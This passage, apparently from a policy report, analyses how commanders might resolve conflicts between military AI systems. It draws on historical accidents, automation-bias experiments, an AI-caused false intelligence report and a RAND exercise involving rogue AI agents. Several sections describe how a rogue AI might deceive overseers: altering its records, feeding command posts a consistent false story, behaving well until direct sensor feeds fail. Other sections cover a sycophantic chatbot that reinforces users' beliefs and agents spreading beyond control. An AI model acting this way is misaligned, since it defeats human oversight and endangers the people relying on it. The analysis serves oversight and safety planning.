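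During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the operators believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

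In both cases, other parts of the force knew that friendly aircraft were flying, which conflicted with the computer's classification, but this information did not reach the people firing in a usable form. A British board of inquiry found that the battery that fired on the Tornado used criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles that were too broad. The electronic identification that should have marked the Tornado as friendly had also failed, and the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived.

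Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar after the aircraft's warning equipment indicated that a radar had locked on to it. Nobody was hurt. Of all these events, this one comes closest to two friendly systems each identifying the other as a threat, though the public record doesn't establish that the Patriot had judged the F-16 to be hostile. It also shows that an armed operator with only a few seconds to decide may fire before the conflict can be resolved.

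The Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a low error rate could have made a large share of missile warnings false. A hypothetical system that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms, and roughly three in ten of its missile warnings would have been about friendly aircraft.

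#### Hawley's research on the operators

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot system for decades when he studied its crews after the shootdowns. He found that the system's designers had automated one task after another without working out what the remaining human job required. The Army had then trained crews in routine drills rather than in judging when the computer might be wrong.

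This encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports and overlook what it does not. A Patriot operator could formally refuse to fire, but spent most of the time watching a system that was nearly always right. People are bad at staying alert in such a role, and they lose the expertise needed to overrule the machine because they rarely practise it.

In a 2017 paper for CNAS, Hawley argued that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army changed both the software and the training after 2003, but he thought it had only partly dealt with the problem. His findings are directly relevant to disputes between AI systems, because an officer who has never had to judge between two systems that usually agree will have little basis for choosing when they disagree.

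### Überlingen, 2002

The midair collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, is the clearest recorded case of a person and a machine giving one crew opposite instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at a right angle, and one air traffic controller in Zurich was directing both.

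Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without help from the ground. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how close they will come. At that height, it issues a traffic advisory when the closest approach is 48 seconds away, which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate, so one crew should be told to climb and the other to descend.

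The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from cockpit recordings and flight data in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev crew started down. At the same moment, their TCAS issued "climb, climb" and the Boeing's issued "descend, descend" |
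| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to descend |
| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS called for a faster descent, and its crew complied |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller did not hear it |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS issued "increase climb" |
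| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died |

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that they would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The altitudes suggest that the controller's instruction would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet and the required vertical separation was 1,000 feet.

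#### Why the Tupolev crew followed the controller

The controller told the crew to descend before TCAS issued its instruction to climb. By the time TCAS did so, the crew had begun to descend and believed that someone who could see the whole situation had taken charge. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend and said the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, which was out of date.

The written rules did not consistently say whether pilots should follow air traffic control or TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying air traffic control as among the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control but told pilots to follow TCAS advisories when the two conflicted. International rules let pilots use their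 own judgement.

The Tupolev crew had studied TCAS but never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing pilots had, but their exercises did not include an advisory that contradicted a controller. The copilot who twice pointed out the instruction to climb probably understood the system best, but he had no official role on that flight, and the instructor outranked him.

#### Why nobody else resolved it

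The controller didn't know the instructions conflicted. TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground, and his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. The Boeing's captain was briefly alone at the controls and then found the radio channel busy, so his crew reported the advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. By then the controller had turned to a third aircraft at another workstation. He had also told the Tupolev crew to look for traffic on their right, although the Boeing was on their left.

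He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The visual collision warning and the main telephone lines were off for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich eleven times, but could not get through.

TCAS might have prevented the collision by reversing its advisories and instructing the Boeing crew to climb. But its logic allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height, to prevent constant changes of direction. Both were descending at almost the same height, so no reversal occurred. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have triggered one, and according to Eurocontrol's analysis, it would have prevented the collision if the Boeing crew had obeyed.

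### The rule that followed, and why it could work

In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots obey a resolution advisory even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its rules to require this in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Japanese investigators had asked for the same change after a near-collision in 2001. Pilots are exempt if obeying would endanger the aircraft. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* gives Eurocontrol's example of a possible collision with terrain.

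The rule works because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft. If both crews obey it, the aircraft should move apart, whereas a controller's instruction to one crew doesn't change the TCAS instruction to the other. The rule also doesn't require anyone to find out whether the controller or TCAS is right, which a crew with 36 seconds could hardly do.

TCAS also takes priority over the controller for only one decision, whether to climb or descend, and for less than a minute. It has fresher data than the controller for that decision, and it intervenes only when the aircraft are already too close, which usually means that the controller's plan has failed. Once the aircraft are apart, it announces "clear of conflict" and the crew returns to the controller's instructions.

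The rule helps only if everyone follows it. The Boeing crew at Überlingen followed TCAS but still died. The BFU therefore called for better training, clearer wording, and automatic transmission of advisories to controllers.

An armed force could copy this approach for some conflicts between its own systems. If two friendly drones are about to collide, a rule fixed in advance can decide which one climbs. A fixed ranking is much riskier when each of two systems flags the other as rogue, because the higher-ranked system may be the rogue one. Civil aviation can give TCAS priority because it rarely makes errors and has no aims of its own. Even TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft transmits, so an enemy who could fake that signal might misdirect a crew that followed the rule.

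### How far the comparison reaches

In each case, some evidence could have settled the conflict. The outcome depended heavily on whether it reached the person deciding.

| Case | Time to decide | Evidence that could settle it | Did it reach the decision-maker in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, June 1980 | Minutes | Direct reports from satellites and radars | Yes |
| Petrov | About 5 minutes | Ground-based radars | No, he decided without it |
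| Vincennes | Under 4 minutes | Altitude and identification data on the ship | No, the crew misread it |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About 1 minute | Knowledge elsewhere of friendly flights | No |
| Überlingen | 36 seconds | Each crew's knowledge of its own TCAS advisory | No |

Five cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they support giving officers a second way to reach the original data when AI assessments conflict. The officers at SAC could reject the false attack warning because they had this access and a little time to examine the data. A force loses this access if it sends everything through one platform.

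These cases provide much less evidence about a system that deceives on purpose. None of the machines was trying to mislead anyone, which made the investigators' work far easier. The Boeing's TCAS computer burned, for example, but the Tupolev's had stored data from it, and investigators could use that data because neither computer would have falsified it. Similarly, the tapes on the Vincennes recorded what the sensors had received, even though the crew had reported something else. A rogue AI system might alter its records, give each command post a consistent story, or behave well until the direct sensor feed was down.

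The record is also more likely to include conflicts that somebody noticed. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of how often its computers or communications equipment produced false information, though its spokesmen estimated that it happened two or three times a year. A six-second false alert on 28 May 1980 stayed out of the public record for more than thirty years, and Petrov's alarm also remained secret for years.

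Errors that produce no visible disagreement are even less likely to be recorded. The crew of Flight 888T had no warning that the aircraft's computers had rejected a working sensor because it disagreed with two frozen ones. The flawed AI-linked intelligence that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship became known only because somebody caught it. If the faulty chip at NORAD had sent every command post false data showing the same plausible attack, and the direct sensor displays had relied on the same equipment, the officers at SAC would have seen no conflict.

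## Can human commanders resolve the conflict in time?

The officers who dismissed NORAD's false attack warning in 1980 had sensor data that bypassed the faulty equipment, a few minutes to study it, long practice at reading it, and the authority to declare the alarm false. A commander whose AI systems contradict each other also needs independent information, time, competence and authority.

A lack of authority or accurate information can be enough to make a person fail. The copilot at Überlingen twice pointed out the instruction to climb, but despite his competence he had no authority on that flight. The captain of the Vincennes had the authority, but his officers gave him the wrong information.

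Meeting one of the four requirements can also make another harder to meet. Gathering independent information takes time, and so does passing a question up to someone with the authority to answer it. A general who can disconnect a battle-management system may need an engineer to read its logs, and that engineer may work for a contractor on another continent.

Leaders may not realise they need a second source. Shanahan warns that AI in and around nuclear command may create "false confidence in the information" that shapes leaders' decisions. He therefore wants nuclear states to examine the conventional sensors and intelligence systems that feed nuclear decisions, as well as the nuclear systems themselves.

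### How much time is there?

The time available depends mostly on the kind of decision. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers recheck targets chosen in advance in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The other times in this table come from the cases in the previous section or are rough general figures.

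| Decision | Time available | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence | About one to four minutes | A second radar, a radio call, a list of friendly flights |
| Nuclear warning | Minutes. A land-based missile takes about half an hour between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine can take much less | Direct reports from separate sensors |
| Strike on a target chosen in advance | A day or two for the final review | New satellite images, public records, an analyst who knows the area |
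| Campaign planning | Weeks or months | Almost anything, including a repeat of the analysis without either system |

Technicians needed 41 minutes to help the crew of the Lufthansa A321 work out which of three sensors to trust. A land-based missile could have flown from one continent to another in that time. So in nuclear warning and air defence, people can realistically use only checks prepared beforehand, such as a direct line to the sensors, and won't have time to investigate which AI system is rogue.

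A campaign planner can resolve the conflict in time. If two systems give conflicting predictions about whether an enemy will defend a port, staff can spend a week finding out why. The danger is that the planner feels no urgency to investigate, and a mistaken assumption then affects hundreds of later decisions that allow much less time.

Targeting lies between these extremes, and AI is changing how long it takes. Albergotti describes how Maven lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging within a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Commanders can use the time saved to check each target or to strike more targets. The pace of the strikes on Iran suggests that US forces used much of it to strike more targets.

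More targets also mean more disputes. Suppose one system recommends 1,000 targets a day, a second system disagrees with 5% of them, and an analyst needs two hours to settle each disagreement. The 50 disputes would take 100 hours of work a day. Five analysts on duty around the clock provide 120 hours, so they can keep up.

If an enemy's decoys raise the disagreement rate to 15%, the systems will produce 150 disputes a day, but the five analysts can settle only 60. The backlog will grow by 90 a day, and officers will have to drop those targets, wait, or approve some without a proper check. Each dispute still takes only two hours, so a test of one analyst handling one dispute would not reveal the problem.

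### Human control and human command

Diplomats, lawyers and engineers often call these requirements meaningful human control, which means that people have enough information, time and power to decide on the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed three components: people make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful; and the weapon is properly designed and tested, and its operators are properly trained.

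The word "meaningful" is important because a right to refuse, like the one the Patriot operators had, is of little use to someone who has a minute to decide and no other source to consult. Designers and commanders can check before a war whether people will have enough time and another source. For the drone squadron with two opposite orders, they could check whether the officer in charge can see evidence from outside both systems, and whether the squadron will wait while the officer looks at it.

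Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that meaningful human control is the wrong standard for armed forces. In their view, it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them, which becomes harder as one soldier directs more machines and communication links become less reliable. They also point out that the term has no agreed definition, and that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

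Their alternative borrows from mission command, which has roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve and how much risk is acceptable. Subordinates then decide how to carry it out, and can keep going when they lose contact. Australian military doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use as their model, lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. None of these requires a commander to approve each action.

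Human command has an advantage when orders conflict, because subordinates may already know what their commander intends. Suppose that before the battle the squadron's commander explained in person that friendly troops would need the bridge on Thursday. If one system then orders the squadron to destroy the bridge and another orders it to hold position, the squadron has a reason to prefer the second order that it could not get from either order's signature, because holding position fits the commander's intent better.

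That reason isn't conclusive, because plans change. The commander may have learned on Wednesday that enemy tanks would reach the bridge first. And the commander's intent helps only if it reached the squadron by a route the rogue system couldn't alter.

Mission command also requires mutual trust, which Australian doctrine treats as shared confidence that depends on competence at the assigned task. When two systems identify each other as rogue, a commander no longer has good grounds to trust either, and a rogue system would exploit the freedom that mission command gives a trusted subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem, marking several principles of mission command as both "Yes and No" for machines, depending on context. They illustrate their proposal with a fictional vignette, so it is still untested.

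A force could reasonably use human command for most of what its machines do but insist on human control over a few decisions. Choosing which of two accused systems to follow should be one of them, because a statement of intent cannot make a rogue system comply.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Both ideas assume that a person given the chance to correct a machine will do so well. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), the largest experiment on this in a military setting, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After a first answer, they could receive advice from an AI system or a human analyst and then change their answer.

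People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether Horowitz and Kahn had described the adviser as highly competent.

The participants were members of the public, not air-defence officers, and each had only one adviser at a time. But if soldiers show the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them more likely to accept a wrong answer. The number of Maven users roughly doubled during 2026, so many must be fairly new to it.

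Defense One (2026) reported on two newer studies, neither of them military. In the first, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that Shaw and Nave had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot, and when it was wrong, accuracy was 15 points lower. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them. A time limit in the second experiment did not remove the pattern, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender".

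These numbers help explain why reliance on AI is hard to train away. If a chatbot with these effects were right 90% of the time, its users would gain (0.9 × 25) − (0.1 × 15), or 21 points on average, which would be a good reason to keep relying on it. But that average covers all questions. It is a poor guide to cases in which two systems give opposite answers, because at least one of them must be wrong.

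The second study, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* by Batista and Griffiths (2026) of Princeton, examined what happens when people use a chatbot to test their own ideas. Its 557 participants tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. A chatbot with default settings tended to give them examples that fitted what they already believed, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". People who saw examples drawn at random from the true rule discovered it about five times as often. An officer who already suspects system A and asks an AI assistant to investigate could get more evidence against A, whether or not A is rogue.

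#### Advice from two systems at once

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports experiments that come closer to a conflict between AI systems. Participants received a recommendation from an AI model and a second opinion from either another person or another AI model. The second opinion made them less likely to follow the first model when it was wrong, but also more likely to reject it when it was right. Both effects appeared whether the second opinion came from a person or an AI model.

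Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the first model is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that it gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are correct. An officer with no second opinion follows all 90 correct ones and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, and so makes 8 mistakes. With a second opinion, the officer follows only 4 of the wrong ones but also rejects 9 of the correct ones, and so makes 13 mistakes. Any accurate system poses this problem, because most of its advice is correct and the officer therefore has far more chances to reject correct advice than to catch wrong advice.

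Lu and colleagues found that, in some cases, people who could choose when to ask another person for a second opinion followed wrong AI advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often. For the military, this favours giving officers an independent analyst to call when they have doubts, rather than a second screen that is always on. But this helps only officers who have doubts, and automation bias makes doubts less likely.

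None of these experiments placed soldiers between two military systems or had one AI system accuse another of being rogue. An accusation might affect people differently from a plain disagreement, because it gives them a reason to ignore everything the other system reports, including any defence it offers.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating through the US military described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation based on four anonymous sources.

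The mistake began with an analyst at Special Operations Command. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account of what the analyst did:

1. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from Special Operations Command Pacific, which has its headquarters in Hawaii. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.
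2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again, this time to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

The military then prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation. They called off the boarding after discovering that the analyst had produced the report with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

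CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The public also has not learned who ordered the closer look, what made them suspicious or how long it took. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to The Straits Times.

The second use of AI, to format the chatbot's answer as an intelligence report, may have mattered as much as the first. A chatbot's answer looks like something to check when it appears in a chat window, but in the usual format of an intelligence report it looks like the work of a trained analyst who has already checked it. The formatting added no evidence and removed a sign that could have made readers careful. A label stating which parts came from a chatbot would have kept that sign, although the experiments on automation bias suggest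 that not everybody would have acted on it.

Officers who received the report through several channels could also have mistaken the repetition for confirmation. If three commands each pass on the same analyst's report, there is still only one source.

The error came from one chatbot, not from a conflict between two AI systems. The chatbot was a sound system that made a mistake, and nothing suggests that it was rogue. A second model with the same manifest and intercepts might have contradicted it and led to an earlier alarm, or might have made the same error. The operation stopped because a person went back to the underlying intelligence, much as the officers at Strategic Air Command went back to the sensors.

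The officials also had just enough time, because ships are slow and a commander can recall a boarding party until the last moment. If the same error had concerned a missile launcher that was about to move, they might have had only minutes to check, and a missile is harder to recall than a helicopter.

One near miss is weak evidence that human review works, because it doesn't show how many similar reports passed unnoticed. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that CNN also found that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output. An officer who receives a report from another command therefore can't assume that anyone checked it in a particular way.

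Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked in September for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they also wanted to know whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. Their letter covered a second case, in which no check came in time.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Most of the dead were children. In June, AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reported that US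 officials had acknowledged in a preliminary finding that their forces were responsible and had blamed outdated intelligence.

Accounts of AI's role differ sharply. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people for the strike on the school. The site lay within a Revolutionary Guard compound and had probably been on a target list that the military compiled over decades. Reviewers did not notice the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite images. Analysts had also missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The sources said AI was mainly used to find unknown or moving targets, and the site was neither. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since an ordinary internet search could have revealed the school.

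The Los Angeles Times found that one analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

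In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which appeared in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. The senators' letter also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data.

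The retired general David Petraeus offered another view in October, saying that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. An old database entry could have listed the school as a military building, Maven could have drawn on that entry and recommended the site, and an officer could have approved it. In all of the accounts, the information was outdated. They differ on whether AI made people less likely to discover this.

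To settle that, investigators would need to know what the reviewers would have done without Maven. If they would have compared new images with old ones, reliance on AI removed a check that might have saved the school. If they would have approved the same old entry by hand, AI made little difference to this strike. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. That pace makes the first possibility more plausible but doesn't prove it. Staff had also reviewed the building before the war, under much less pressure, and had not corrected the entry.

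The Pentagon's findings might settle which account is right, but as of late October it had not published them. It had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. For now, Bloomberg's account has the better-placed sources because they took part in the review, while Albergotti's account was published less than three weeks after the strike.

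Petraeus's point is less conclusive than it seems, because a human decision protects people only if it adds something to the machine's recommendation. An officer who approves a target by looking at the same outdated entry that the software used has not checked the target independently.

Minab was also a conflict of assessments, although nobody recognized it as one. An analyst had recorded that the building had changed, but the target database still listed it as a naval facility. The military had almost seven years to resolve the contradiction and people with the competence and authority to do it, but the two records were in systems that never compared them. Software that searches for such contradictions and sends them to a person could help a great deal. It would also give analysts more disputes to settle, so there would need to be enough analysts to handle them.

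### When officials cannot tell who attacked

Conflicts between AI assessments that no headquarters can settle may reach a head of government, who will have advisers rather than engineers in the room. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a scenario that put people in roughly this position during an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation.

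In the two-hour exercise, participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first turn, they learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

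In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they had not communicated any aims.

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven at senior level, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

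In the first turn, every group argued about who was behind the attack, because the best responses were incompatible:

- If China had attacked, participants considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent had attacked, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agent spread.

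The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Participants dealt with this partly by looking for "no-regret" responses, which make sense whoever is responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

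Participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps. A commander with two AI systems under suspicion could feel the same pressure to disconnect one quickly.

Some no-regret responses still work when each AI system flags the other as rogue. Officers can copy the logs to a separate machine and open a voice line to their units without knowing which system is rogue. Isolation fits the description less well, because cutting off a suspect data centre also cuts off whatever depends on it. If both systems are suspect, isolating both may leave the headquarters with no picture of the battle, and the response is then "no-regret" only in the sense that the officers accepted that risk in advance.

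The exercise provides limited evidence. RAND's analysts worked from notes of the discussions and did not count votes or measure the quality of decisions. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs. The participants had no AI systems offering them rival explanations, and the facilitators told them the answer after the first turn. Real officials might wait much longer for an answer, or receive conflicting answers from different systems.

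Participants also doubted that they could carry out what they recommended. All four groups questioned whether the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, since private companies own most of them and many come from abroad. Some suggested physical shutdown switches, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. In one run, participants noticed that an AI agent that had spread so widely would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too, so the president's advisers might have no trustworthy way to coordinate a response even if they agreed on the right order.

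## What should weapons do while the conflict is unresolved?

While headquarters works out which of its two AI systems is rogue, the drone squadron is still in the air and the air-defence batteries are still loaded. Commanders have to decide in advance what these weapons do during that time. They could order every weapon to hold fire, but people will die if a real missile is on its way.

### Holding fire, striking back or carrying on

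Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leads to the less dangerous state. On a train, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. In the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command applied this idea to its nuclear bombers. After a warning, it could send them towards the Soviet Union before anyone had confirmed the attack. Each crew flew to a fixed point outside Soviet airspace and turned back there unless it received a coded order to continue. A bomber would therefore return if its radio failed or its headquarters had been destroyed.

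This procedure protects against a missing order but not a false one. In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel about such bombers, the disaster begins when a technical fault sends one group the code to attack. Two AI systems that each report the other as unreliable may both still be sending orders, so a force that copied the bomber rule would have to decide which orders are valid.

In a fail-deadly design, by contrast, a loss of command leads to attack. The best-known example is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which may still exist in some form. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once somebody had activated it, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and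 passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter was therefore less automatic than its nickname suggests. It required signs of an explosion as well as a broken link, and a person still had to launch the missiles. A rogue system that controlled the communications network could have faked the broken link, but it would also have had to fake the signs of an explosion.

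A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault, but with fewer functions. The drone squadron could still fly, avoid collisions and send back pictures while its weapons stayed locked. This is often better than a complete stop, because the pictures may help officers settle the dispute. But the fallback mode is also software, and it runs so rarely that engineers may not notice its faults.

In August 2010, an unmanned US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. Its software should have sent it back to base, but it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault. The helicopter landed safely because operators were able to regain control from another ground station after the fail-safe failed.

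### Always and never

Nuclear forces need positive control, which ensures that weapons always work when ordered, and negative control, which ensures that they never work otherwise. These demands can conflict, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. Either demand would be fairly easy to meet alone. Locking a missile in a vault would prevent unauthorized launches, and letting any sergeant fire it would make it almost always available. But most measures that help with one demand make the other harder to meet. Code locks on American weapons, for example, help prevent unauthorized use but make it harder to ensure that the weapons work when ordered.

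Governments can check the "never" half with fail-safe reviews, periodic independent examinations of how well nuclear systems resist accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI may undermine assumptions behind past reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A mutual accusation is strong evidence that at least one system is not behaving as designed.

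If weapons ignore disputed orders, they will sometimes ignore an order that their commanders really gave, but if they obey, they will sometimes obey a rogue system.

### How sure is sure enough?

A force can choose between these errors by comparing the harm each would do. An order is genuine here if the legitimate commanders want it carried out, and false otherwise. Let *p* be the chance that a disputed order is genuine, *W* the harm from obeying a false order, and *H* the harm from ignoring a genuine one.

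If the force obeys, it pays *W* whenever the order is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it ignores the order, it pays *H* whenever the order is genuine, so the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Obeying costs less if

(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *H*

which rearranges to

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *H*)

The costs in this table are invented, and only their ratio affects the threshold. The 72% comes from the earlier example, where it is the chance that the less suspect system is sound after each system has accused the other. We assume for now that a sound system sends only genuine orders and a rogue system sends only false ones.

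| | Order to strike a bridge | Order to intercept a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of obeying a false order (*W*) | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of ignoring a genuine order (*H*) | 1 | 20 |
| Threshold | 95% | 20% |
| Expected cost of obeying at 72% | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Expected cost of ignoring at 72% | 0.72 | 14.4 |
| Better choice | Hold fire | Fire |

At the same 72%, the default should be to hold a strike but to go ahead with an interception. A false order to strike the bridge could kill the friendly troops crossing it, while a genuine one can usually wait. A false order to intercept wastes a missile and may give away the battery's position, but ignoring a genuine one could mean losing an entire base.

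If no friendly aircraft are nearby, the interception threshold is so low that the battery should fire even if the order comes from the more suspect system, which has only a 28% chance of being sound. If a mistaken launch could kill a friendly crew, as it did when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, *W* might be 60 instead of 5, which would raise the threshold to 75%. The battery should then hold fire even if the order comes from the less suspect system, which has a 72% chance of being sound. The right default therefore depends on what other aircraft are nearby, and the battery needs a source for that information outside the two disputed systems.

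Waiting is a third option for the strike order. Suppose a patrol aircraft can establish within an hour whether the order is genuine, and an hour's delay causes a loss of 0.2. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.2, compared with 0.72 for ignoring the order and 5.6 for obeying it. For an interception, waiting an hour is the same as ignoring the order. For nuclear retaliation, whether waiting is a separate option depends on the time available. Shanahan notes that a leader who plans to launch on warning may have only minutes, while in other situations leaders may have days or weeks.

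The rule should use the chance that the order is genuine, which is slightly lower than the chance that the sender is sound, because sound systems make mistakes. If one in twenty of a sound system's strike orders is mistaken, *p* falls from 72% to about 68%. Even for a system that nobody had accused, *p* would reach only 95%, just short of the exact threshold of 95.2%. At that threshold, the force should never strike on that system's order alone.

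Commanders also have to choose *W* and *H*, which means putting numbers on the loss of friendly soldiers, civilians and opportunities. They should do this before a war, since a crew that believes a missile is coming towards it is likely to exaggerate the harm of holding fire.

### The fragility trap

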